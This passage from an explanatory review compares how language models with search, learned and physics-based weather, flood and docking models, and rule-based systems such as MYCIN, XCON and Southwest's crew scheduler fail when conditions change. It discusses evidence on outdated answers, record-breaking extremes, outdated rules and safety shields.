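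Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether models can work out from dates that a document no longer applies. For 50 changes in guidance, they kept the old document the same and dated the question either before or after the change. Dates alone made little difference to the answers. When the prompt stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 47. When a table gave the same information, Llama also switched in all 50.

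If the store records when each document stopped applying, an ordinary program can remove expired documents before the language model reads anything. This would be a real constraint on what the model receives, but it would depend on somebody keeping the dates correct. Ahmed and colleagues tried a milder version that ranked newer documents higher, and it reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit became small when dates were missing, and incorrect dates sometimes put outdated documents first.

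### Correct pages that models don't open

Retrieval can also fail when a current page is available. In one test by Walters and colleagues, the date in the prompt was August 2026 and the question was whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. GPT-5.6 Luna searched once, received 18 results and opened none. It answered that he was and cited an outdated article on PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March.

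Luna opened no page in 54% of its live searches. In the controlled test, answers that relied only on search-result extracts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. Models may read more for some questions than for others, so this comparison alone doesn't establish that reading prevents errors. An experiment using claims about 50 athletes who had changed clubs gives better evidence. The table shows how often models accepted a claim that named the old club.

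| | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| List of search results | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| Current page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Putting the page in the prompt nearly eliminated the errors of the two larger models and halved those of qwen3-8b. But qwen3-8b accepted the old club far more often with search results than with no documents. The extracts probably misled it, since about 70% of the result lists for athletes in the main test contained the old club. Some listed pages failed to open, which may have raised the figures for gpt-oss-20b and qwen3-8b. Search reduced errors over the whole set of facts, but it introduced new silent failures on these claims.

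qwen3-8b made its eight remaining errors even though the correct page was in the prompt. To investigate such errors, Walters and colleagues measured how strongly each layer of the network favoured the old and new clubs. When qwen3-8b failed, the page had often put the new club ahead in some of the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few.

### What a citation guarantees

A citation lets the reader check an answer, but nothing in the system forces the answer to agree with the source. Walters and colleagues call a citation unfaithful if the cited page contradicts the answer. In the controlled test, 1% of Luna's graded answers and 9.4% of qwen3-8b's had unfaithful citations. When the questions included a request for sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers were unfaithful, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers. A reader who opened the cited page would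 therefore have caught most of the outdated answers. The other six citations for outdated answers may have led to outdated pages, in which case checking the source would not have helped.

Software could do some of this checking by comparing each answer with the cited page and withholding those that disagree. For a club or a revenue figure, a simple text match may be enough. For a medical recommendation, checking would usually require another language model, which can also misread the page. The system would then abstain more often, but it could still give a wrong answer from an outdated page.

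Few of these studies report abstention alongside accuracy. Walters and colleagues leave abstentions out of their accuracy figures, so a model could score well by answering only easy questions, though the number of claims judged in each condition roughly indicates how often models abstained. Ahmed and colleagues' formula counts any answer other than the current one as a failure, so a model that only pointed out a conflict might score no better than one that gave the old answer. Tests of retrievers don't measure abstention, because a retriever normally returns its ten best documents even if none is relevant.

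Giving a model the option to abstain can greatly reduce how often it accepts false claims. Walters and colleagues compared free-form replies with a fixed format that allowed the answer "CANNOT VERIFY". Without search, the fixed format reduced the rate at which Luna accepted false claims by 17.5 percentage points. Most chatbot users don't specify such a format, so they may get more silent failures than these tests suggest.

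## Physical models and learned models on rare or new cases

Physical laws are explicit rules that should hold even for events nobody has seen before. A record-breaking heatwave follows the same laws as a mild afternoon. Weather forecasters, flood forecasters and drug-discovery chemists use both models built on these laws and models fitted to data, and later measurements show which predictions were closer.

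Physical models also contain fitted parts. For example, a weather model can't simulate every cloud, so its developers approximate the effect of clouds with formulas whose constants they tune to observations.

| Field | Stated in a physical model | Fitted in a physical model | Fitted in a learned model | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Equations of air motion | Effects of clouds and other small processes | How the whole atmosphere changes over the next few hours | Weather beyond anything in the training years |
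| River flow | Water moves between soil, air and river | Properties of the soil and channels | How flow depends on past weather | Larger floods, unmeasured rivers |
| Drug binding | Forces between atoms | Weights of the different forces | Where atoms lie in known structures | Unfamiliar proteins or molecules |

Learned weather models also depend a good deal on physics, as *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) points out. Most train on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The usual one is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

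### Training without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) controlled which cases were new to FourCastNet by removing them from its training data. FourCastNet is a learned model that predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to predict the next six hours.

The researchers trained one version of the model on all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For a second version, they removed every sample in which air pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, so this removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For a third version, the control, they removed the same number of samples but kept the strong cyclones. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure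 fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

The first and third versions forecast these storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. The second version's forecasts barely went below 980 hPa. When started from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. The error was not visible in the output, which looked like an ordinary forecast of a moderate storm. The usual scores would not have revealed the problem either, because the second version did about as well as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the strong ones.

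The training data still contained pressures below 988 hPa in storms outside the tropics. These examples didn't help the model, probably because such storms get their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water. But when the researchers removed strong cyclones only from the western Pacific, the model did much better on the strong ones there, because it could apply what it had learned from other oceans. On 3 of the 13 Pacific test storms, it matched the version trained on all the data.

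Sun and colleagues then looked at a physical constraint. In a cyclone, above the layer of air slowed by the surface, the inward push of the pressure difference roughly balances the outward forces on the circling air:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Here V is the wind speed around the centre, r is the distance from it, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, g is gravity and f depends on the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance whether or not it had trained on strong cyclones. The violation therefore can't explain why only one version failed, and Sun and colleagues doubt that enforcing the balance would have fixed that failure. Weak and strong cyclones both satisfy the equation, so it doesn't determine whether a storm will intensify.

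The experiment is strong evidence that this network could not extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones. It doesn't show that a physical model would have done better, because the researchers didn't run one on the same storms.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Learned models usually outperform physical models in ordinary conditions. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast, a learned model, beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast, on 90% of 1,380 measures.

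*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on record-breaking weather. A record was a value more extreme than any at the same place in the same calendar month between 1979 and 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce thousands.

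Over the whole year, GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three learned models had smaller wind errors. On record-breaking events, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead. The learned models made hot records too cool and cold records too warm, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as we would expect if their forecasts were capped near the old record. HRES's error on cold records hardly grew with the margin.

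Testing only on extremes that occurred favours a model that predicts extremes too often, because its false alarms on other days don't count. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on the cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

These records are less novel than the cyclones that Sun and colleagues removed. A record January temperature in one place may be ordinary there in April, or in January a few hundred kilometres away, so the networks had probably trained on many similar values.

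### What a single forecast represents

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that comparisons like this one are unfair. The three learned models each give a single forecast and are trained to keep the average error small, which works best when the forecast is roughly the average of the possible outcomes. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather.

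Suppose the record is 40°C, and on certain days there is an 80% chance of 36°C and a 20% chance of 41°C. A model that forecasts the average, 37°C, never predicts a record, although one occurs on a fifth of these days. If the model instead picked one of the two outcomes at random, with the right probabilities, it would predict records about as often as they occur. Learned models can therefore predict too few records because they were trained to output the average, even if they have no trouble extrapolating.

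Wessel and colleagues also use this argument to explain why HRES had smaller errors on record days, but it doesn't explain that result. In the example, the average is 4 degrees too low whenever a record occurs. The random pick is exactly right on a fifth of the record days and 5 degrees too low on the rest, so its root-mean-square error is about 4.5 degrees, larger than the average's 4. HRES must have had some other advantage. It may have had better information about which days would break records, or a general tendency towards extremes. Wessel and colleagues found that on record days HRES was hotter than the average of ECMWF's other physical forecasts more than 80% of the time, while a random pick would be hotter only about half the time.

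Their main comparison avoids this problem by using ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. For heat over land in 2022, they tested two learned ensembles (WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen), ECMWF's physical ensemble, and a version of the physical ensemble with a simple statistical correction fitted to its past errors at each location. The first two columns show how much better each did than the uncorrected physical ensemble in forecasts three days ahead, using one score for all temperatures and another for whether a record would occur. The other columns give ranges over lead times of up to five days.

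| | Improvement, all temperatures | Improvement, record heat | Records hotter than every forecast in the set | Error of the average forecast on records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | | | 39–45% | 2.8–4.1°C |
| Physical, corrected | 14% | 14% | 9–16% | 1.4–2.9°C |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% | 11–21% | 1.4–2.9°C |
| WeatherNext2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% | 1.4–2.9°C |

The learned ensembles' advantage was about as large on records as on ordinary days, so there is no sign that they are especially weak on records. The correction adds no physics but removed most of the physical ensemble's misses, so many of those misses came from systematic errors in temperatures near the ground. However, the corrected ensemble then predicted records too often, while the learned ensembles predicted about the right number.

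The ranking also depends on which dataset is treated as the truth. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The table uses the operational analysis, on which developers had fine-tuned both learned models. Neither type of model was consistently better when measured against ERA5, but the learned ensembles were 7% to 19% better at predicting records when measured against 5,778 weather stations. The station result is the most convincing because neither learned model had been trained directly on the station data.

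Wessel and colleagues accept that learned models may still have trouble extrapolating. Their test covers one variable in one year, and they define records relative to 1979–2017. If the fine-tuning data included later heatwaves, some of these records were not new to the models.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they tested different learned models. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), the researcher Leonardo Olivetti calls the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested an "older generation". Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies and conclude that physical models keep their advantage on record-breaking events. However, they excluded preprints such as the one by Wessel and colleagues, and they describe the evidence on these events as narrow.

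### Cyclone paths and wind speeds

A storm may be extreme in only some respects. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. For 41 storms in 2025, they compared how much probability each ensemble gave to the storm's actual path. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext2, did better than ECMWF's physical ensemble on about 90% of these storms, and GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, did better on 78%.

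Both learned models underestimated the strongest winds, while the physical ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed below 10%. This may be mainly because the learned models reproduce an error in their training data, ERA5, rather than because such winds are rare. ERA5, which was produced partly with a physical model, also understates cyclone winds, and the learned models' wind speeds stayed close to ERA5's even after fine-tuning on the operational analysis, where winds are stronger.

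Sun and colleagues point out that a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. Learned models can lose their advantage over physical models when the path itself is unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physical models overall between 2020 and 2024, but worse than them for the few storms that turned suddenly.

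A forecast's usefulness also depends on the cost of a false alarm. Messori and colleagues describe a comparison of HRES with AIFS, ECMWF's learned model. HRES caught more of the extremes but gave more false alarms, so it was more valuable where protection is cheap relative to the damage, while AIFS was more valuable where protection is expensive.

### Floods and missing rain

River forecasting provides a direct test of adding a physical law to a network. In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) used an LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps a running memory of past weather. They also used a second version whose architecture forces it to conserve mass, so it can't create or destroy water.

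They compared both networks with two models that hydrologists had built from knowledge of how catchments work. The Sacramento Model represents a catchment in simplified form, and the US National Water Model simulates its physical processes. The test included floods with long return periods. (A flood with a return period of 100 years has a 1% chance of occurring in any year.)

Both networks remained more accurate than the other two models on extreme floods, even when the training period contained no such floods. But Frame and colleagues report that the constraint, although it is a true law, made the network less accurate on extreme events, where we might expect it to help most.

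Measurement errors are a likely reason. Suppose a storm drops 120 mm of rain on a catchment, but the gauges record only 80 mm because the heaviest rain fell between them, and 90 mm then runs into the river. Mass is conserved in the real catchment, but a model that conserves mass applies the constraint to the recorded 80 mm, so it can't produce 90 mm of flow unless it takes 10 mm from water already stored in the ground. An unconstrained network can learn from earlier storms that this river usually carries more water than the recorded rainfall would produce.

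In later work, Frame (2023) found that networks do learn to correct for data errors that vary over place and time, and that enforcing mass balance reduces the overall skill of river models. But this effect accounts for only a small part of the difference between networks and simplified physical models. The rest may come from other simplifications in how the physical models describe a catchment.

Frame also cites earlier studies in which networks made accurate predictions for rivers not in their training data. These networks can train on many rivers at once, so a new river may resemble several of the training rivers, much as a Pacific cyclone resembles an Atlantic one.

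A network that has learned to correct the measurements could do worse in a changed climate. Rain gauges tend to miss more snow than rain. If winters warm and more of the snow falls as rain, the gauges will miss less, and a correction learned in colder decades will add too much water. The recorded numbers would then fit mass conservation better, so enforcing it might improve accuracy even though it reduced accuracy in the old climate.

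### Fitting a molecule into a protein

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. A physics-based docking program starts with the protein's structure, tries the drug molecule in many positions and scores each one by estimating the forces between atoms. Learned models instead predict the position from patterns in known structures. The newest kind, co-folding models, predict the protein's shape and the molecule's position together. AlphaFold 3 is the best-known example.

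*PoseBusters* (2023) reports that learned docking methods often gave physically impossible positions and generalised poorly to proteins with unfamiliar sequences. Its software tests whether a position is physically valid, for example by checking whether atoms overlap. A predicted position can be close to the true one on average and still fail this test. If part of a molecule can point in either of two directions, a model trained to keep the average error small may place that part in between, where it doesn't fit.

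These validity rules apply to every protein, and a network with a good average score may still break them. Checking its predictions against the rules therefore adds information that training did not supply, although a position that passes the check can still be wrong.

To measure the effect of novelty, researchers group test cases by similarity to the training data. *Pose Prediction*, a blog post about the PoseBusters work, describes three groups of proteins with high, medium and low similarity. Learned models tended to do better on proteins more similar to the training data. An overall score therefore depends heavily on how many familiar proteins the test contains.

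Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues did the same for co-folding models with a collection called Runs N' Poses. According to a summary on PREreview, a preprint review site, it contains 2,600 structures, and the accuracy of AlphaFold 3 and three similar models fell significantly as similarity to the training data decreased. According to the benchmark's page on Polaris, a prediction is successful only if the molecule's position is within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of the true one and its contacts with the protein are also accurate. IPT Online's *Co-Folding Models* reports that success fell almost linearly, to about 20% on the most unfamiliar positions.

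The decline is gradual, but its cause is less certain. Molecules unlike any in the training data may also be larger or more flexible, which would make them harder for any method. Running a physics-based program on the same groups would help to separate the effect of this difficulty from the effect of unfamiliarity.

On average, learned methods now do well against physical ones. Morehead and Cheng (2024) found that co-folding models generally outperformed both conventional docking and earlier learned docking. However, a co-folding model has to predict the shape of the pocket as well as the position of the molecule, whereas a docking program starts with a protein structure. If that structure comes from an experiment with the molecule in place, the pocket already has the right shape.

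*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* compared three co-folding models with DOCK3.7, a physics-based program, on compounds absent from the models' training sets. According to its reviewers, the co-folding models were better at predicting the positions and binding strengths of known binders, while DOCK3.7 was better at picking out promising compounds from a large collection. The co-folding models failed to predict rare changes in the protein's shape, though they sometimes still placed the compound correctly. Many of the tests used a single protein, Mac1, which may have been represented in the training sets even though the compounds were new.

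Altering the protein's binding pocket would show more directly whether a model has learned about forces. If we replace the parts that hold the molecule with parts that block it, a model that has learned how atoms interact should predict a different position for the molecule, while one that relies on resemblance to a known structure would leave it where it was.

Learned models can also regain accuracy when they are given relevant examples. In *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, Walters describes PEARL, a newer co-folding model that can use structures from the project it is being applied to. Its developers reported significantly better predictions when it used them.

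### Physical laws with learned parts

A constraint improves accuracy on new cases only if it still holds for the data the model receives and rules out errors the model would otherwise make. The validity checks for molecules meet both conditions. Mass conservation did not meet the first condition when the gauges missed rain. Wind balance holds in strong cyclones, but it does not rule out the error that mattered, which was predicting a weak storm.

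Hybrid models use physical laws for some processes and learned components for the rest. Messori and colleagues report that hybrids give some of the largest and most consistent improvements in forecasts of extreme weather. They count even systems that only adjust a physical forecast afterwards as hybrids, like the corrected ensemble in the heat comparison.

NeuralGCM combines physical and learned models more closely. According to *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025), its equations simulate the large-scale movement of the atmosphere, and a neural network supplies the effects of processes too small for the equations to resolve. The network learned from the difference between the equations' output and ERA5. *FAST-ML* (2026) uses a similar division for cyclone intensity, with physical limits on the energy available to the storm.

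A warmer climate tests whether the learned part of a model still works when conditions change. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight learned and hybrid models from six groups, all trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. Given the observed sea temperatures up to 2024, the models simulated the historical climate about as well as a conventional physical model, although some underestimated the warming trend. When the researchers raised sea temperatures everywhere by 2 and 4 degrees, the models' predictions diverged, much like those of the epidemic models that fitted the same early case counts.

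*Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) found that NeuralGCM simulated the development of storms outside the tropics about as well as physical models. But its high-altitude temperatures and winds responded differently to uniformly warmer seas than those in the physical models did. Nobody has observed a world with such seas, so these tests use the physical models' predictions as the standard. A difference from them is a reason to suspect that NeuralGCM is wrong, but it isn't proof, since the physical models also contain parts tuned to the present climate.

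Henn and colleagues also barred the models from using carbon dioxide levels as an input. Carbon dioxide rose steadily throughout the training period, so a network can use it to tell the date and learn when particular events happened, such as major El Niños. This would be useless for predicting any other period. Without that input, a network can still learn some effects of carbon dioxide indirectly, because sea temperatures rose at the same time. A physical model can include equations for how the gas absorbs heat, so its predictions don't depend on carbon dioxide and sea temperatures continuing to rise together.

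## Rule-based systems whose rules no longer fit

Most rules in working software describe things that people change, such as a company's products or an airline's routes. Other rules stay the same, such as the rules of Sudoku or those for how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, which also hold in a warmer climate. Experiments with fixed rules like these can't show what happens when a system's rules stop matching the world. The evidence on that comes mostly from accounts of individual systems, which are hard to compare.

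### What "brittle" meant

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called the expert systems of his time "brittle" because they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually didn't recognise their own limitations. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, used "brittle" to describe systems that had trouble with problems their builders had not foreseen.

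McCarthy's main example is MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked about symptoms, test results and suspected bacteria, applied the rules whose conditions matched the answers, and recommended antibiotics. McCarthy reports that, when used as intended, MYCIN scored higher than practising physicians and about as high as specialists in bacterial disease.

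MYCIN failed in two ways outside its intended use. Scientists came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and when a user entered a new bacterium of this kind, the program returned "unrecognized response". When a user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, it recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were over.

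MYCIN abstained in the first case and failed silently in the second. The difference probably comes from its vocabulary. MYCIN had no symbol for the new bacterium, so no rule could match it. It evidently had one for the cholera bacterium, and its rules gave bad advice about an infection they were not written for. MYCIN also could not represent illness or death, so its designers would have had to extend its vocabulary before they could state that the patient should survive.

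McCarthy chose the cholera example to make a point, and nobody had put MYCIN into routine use, so the example doesn't show how often such failures would have harmed patients. He points out that a doctor would presumably also know to treat the diarrhoea. A language model would probably do better than MYCIN here, because its training text covers cholera. But similar background knowledge may also have caused errors when language models translated statements such as "all men are immortal" into logic.

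### Rewriting half the rules every year

Rules can also go out of date while the task stays the same. XCON, originally called R1, configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). McDermott explains in *The Formative Years* that XCON took a customer's order, worked out which parts to add or replace to make the order complete and consistent, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. DEC's factories began using it regularly in January 1980.

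DEC's XCON is an example of a rule-based system that kept up with changes in the world because people kept rewriting its rules. It had 772 rules in 1980 and 6,200 after seven years, with about half of them changing every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). That is roughly 12 rules every working day. The paper describes the system's performance as satisfactory but says that the system was becoming harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language for its successor.

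Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, cite a similar figure, DEC's estimate that 40% to 50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year. This is weak confirmation, because both figures seem to come from people who worked on XCON. More usefully, Wright and colleagues found a similar rate for some of AT&T's telephone equipment, which their own system, PROSE, configured.

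One of PROSE's rules concerned a shelf with seven slots, which held two kinds of circuit pack, one for carrying signals and one for monitoring them. The rule was

signal packs ≤ 7 − monitoring packs.

If AT&T brought out an eight-slot version of the shelf and nobody edited the rule, a customer who needed eight signal packs and no monitoring packs would get an unnecessary second shelf. The order would obey every stated rule, so no check against those rules would reveal the waste. PROSE checked its rules for contradictions, and this caught many mistakes, but an outdated rule can be consistent with all the others.

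Some rules also last longer than others. Wright and colleagues explain that most of their rules came from the product's physical structure, while others came from marketing decisions or manufacturing costs. A marketing rule can change suddenly even when the equipment stays the same.

### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

Southwest Airlines' breakdown is a popular example of software that failed when conditions changed. Between 21 December 2022 and 2 January 2023, during and after a winter storm, the airline cancelled about 16,700 flights and stranded around two million passengers. The two most detailed accounts come from the company and its pilots' union, both interested parties.

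*Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Andrew Watterson, 2023), the US Senate testimony of Southwest's chief operating officer, explains how the trouble spread. Southwest cancelled nearly all its flights for more than a day at Denver and Chicago Midway, which together were the base for a quarter of its flight crews. Crews usually worked three-day sequences of flights across the country, so a crew that couldn't leave Denver on the first day left later flights elsewhere without a crew.

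Watterson says that SkySolver, Southwest's software for reassigning crews, never stopped working. But the airline was cancelling flights at short notice, and its schedulers couldn't record the resulting changes fast enough. Without up-to-date crew schedules, the software couldn't find crews for the uncovered flights. Casey Murray (2023), in the union's *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* testimony, says that SkySolver "was never designed to look back", and quotes Southwest's chief executive as saying that it was having to solve problems already in the past.

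This kind of failure can be sudden because a backlog starts to grow once changes arrive faster than schedulers can record them. Suppose the schedulers can record 300 crew changes an hour. If cancellations cause 250 changes an hour, the records stay current, but at 350 the backlog grows by 50 an hour, and after 20 hours 1,000 changes are missing. The solver might cope well with either rate if it had the right data. A limit on recording would also explain why cutting the schedule helped. Southwest cancelled two-thirds of its flights from 27 to 29 December, which gave it time to move crews and aircraft into position, and it returned to a full schedule on the 30th with few problems.

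This evidence doesn't show that constraint solving failed. Neither witness blames false rules, such as incorrect limits on how long crews may work. Murray says Southwest's mixture of systems lacked the capacity to produce crew solutions for so many late cancellations. This could mean that the search was too slow, but he gives no running times. Watterson places the fault earlier, in the records the solver received, and in the lack of a function to handle a large backlog of broken crew schedules.

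The closest thing to a wrong specification was in another program, the Baker, which Southwest used to reroute aircraft and passengers after a disruption. According to Murray, it took little account of crews, so its recovery plan didn't match where the crews were. The workshop schedule that ignored the paint booth's limit had a similar fault.

Many of the other causes had nothing to do with software. Watterson lists too little de-icing equipment, frozen ground equipment, weather worse than forecast and poor communication between departments. He names poor preparation for winter as the root cause in the transcript of the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee hearing *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023). Murray adds that the airline had too few engine covers and offered overtime incentives too late. Southwest has an interest in blaming the weather and the union has an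 interest in blaming management, but they agree that the changes came faster than the airline's crew-scheduling process could handle.

Regulators did not settle the question. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) shows that the $140 million penalty was for slow refunds, late flight notifications and inadequate customer service. The department closed a separate investigation into unrealistic scheduling without making a finding. In 2025 it waived the last $11 million of the penalty because Southwest had spent $112.4 million on its operations centre, partly on software to help aircraft and crews recover from disruption. Among the ten largest US airlines, Southwest had risen from sixth to third for punctuality and from eighth to third for completing its flights. But the earlier rankings cover all of 2022, including the breakdown, and the later ones cover only January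 to September 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how the new software would handle another December storm.

Murray also mentions that other airlines used SkySolver during the same storm without trouble. We know about this success only because Southwest's failure led to a Senate hearing. Scheduling programs that work during a storm rarely get such attention, so we can't use case reports to estimate how often rule-based systems fail. We also can't use them to judge whether a learned system would have done better, because none was used in the same storm or on the same orders as XCON. A learned scheduler would also have needed current crew records.

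### Shields

Rules can also constrain a learned system. A shield is software that checks each action a learned controller proposes and blocks or changes any that would violate a formal specification. Marra and colleagues note that a shield can work during training as well as in use, which is valuable when a mistake made while learning could hurt somebody. They caution that its guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the environment.

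A hypothetical warehouse robot drives towards a wall at 4 m/s. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its deceleration under braking. If the shield's model assumes that a is 4 m/s², as on a dry floor, the robot needs 2 metres to stop. The shield therefore doesn't override the controller until the robot is 2 metres from the wall, then applies the brakes. We can prove that the robot never hits the wall if the brakes perform as assumed.

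On a wet floor, the braking deceleration a might be only 2 m/s². The robot then needs 4 metres to stop but still starts braking 2 metres from the wall, so it hits the wall at about 2.8 m/s. The shield has applied its rule correctly, and the proof is still valid for a floor that allows the assumed deceleration.

How often the robot crashes depends on the controller as well. Suppose the floor is wet on 5% of approaches.

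| Controller | Collisions without the shield | Collisions with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes 5 metres from the wall | 0% | 0% |
| Never brakes | 100% | 5% |

So a shield with a wrong model can still prevent most accidents. However, a controller trained behind a shield might learn to behave as in the second row, because it never experiences the crashes that would teach it to brake early. The shield would make training safer, but could then leave the robot more dependent on the shield's model being right.

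A shield that assumes the deceleration possible on the more slippery floor, 2 m/s², prevents collisions on both floors. But it starts braking 4 metres from the wall, so it stops the robot 2 metres too early when the floor is dry. It also fails if spilled oil reduces the deceleration below 2 m/s².

Marra and colleagues mention another remedy, which is to give a probability instead of a certainty. If the brakes achieve at least 2 m/s² on 99.9% of approaches, the cautious shield fails on at most 0.1% of them. That risk still adds up over thousands of approaches, and the 99.9% is itself an assumption about the environment that distribution shift can make wrong.

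A shield also needs more computation when it plans further ahead. It can use one formula to stop before a wall, but to avoid moving vehicles it may have to consider sequences of actions. With five possible actions at each step, there are nearly 10 million ten-step sequences.

### What a repair costs

When the world changes, somebody has to edit the rules of a constraint-based system or retrain a learned one. Hours of expert work give a rough way to compare the two. If changing and testing one of XCON's rules takes two hours, rewriting 3,100 of them a year would take 6,200 hours, or more than three full-time staff. If an expert can check one past order in ten minutes, the same time would produce about 37,000 labelled examples for a learned system. We don't know whether that would have been enough to match XCON, but retraining seems less excessive when compared with a year of rule changes than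 with a single edit.

Rules have a clear advantage when people know about a change in advance. An engineer who learns that the new shelf has eight slots can change the 7 in the rule to an 8 before the first one goes on sale. A system that learns only from past orders has no orders for the new shelf to learn from on that day. This matters because, as Wright and colleagues stress, a configurator has to change when the products do.

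The advantage disappears when nobody knows what has changed. If rain gauges start to catch more of the winter's snow, nobody can correct the rule until they have collected measurements. By then a learned model may be able to adjust from the same data, and Zhao and colleagues' experiments with letter strings suggest that it may not need much.

Concept shift makes retraining harder because some of the old examples now have wrong answers. If a bank tightens its policy on certain loans, somebody has to remove or relabel the earlier approvals, or collect enough new decisions to outweigh them. Finding the affected examples requires nearly the same knowledge as writing the new rule. Once the bank has that rule, it can relabel the old cases automatically and retrain on them.

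Editing rules and retraining a model can both cause new errors elsewhere. In a system like XCON, one rule's action can determine which rule applies next, so a small edit may affect orders that seem unrelated. Wright and colleagues report that the XCON team split the rules into modules because the product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain. Retraining can change a model's answer to any input. For example, Stacey and colleagues' fine-tuning made models worse on harder data.

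Some repairs take more than editing a rule. Southwest had to add a new function to its crew software. Watterson told the senators that the function had been through two rounds of testing and would go live the next day, about six weeks after the breakdown. The de-icing equipment would take longer.
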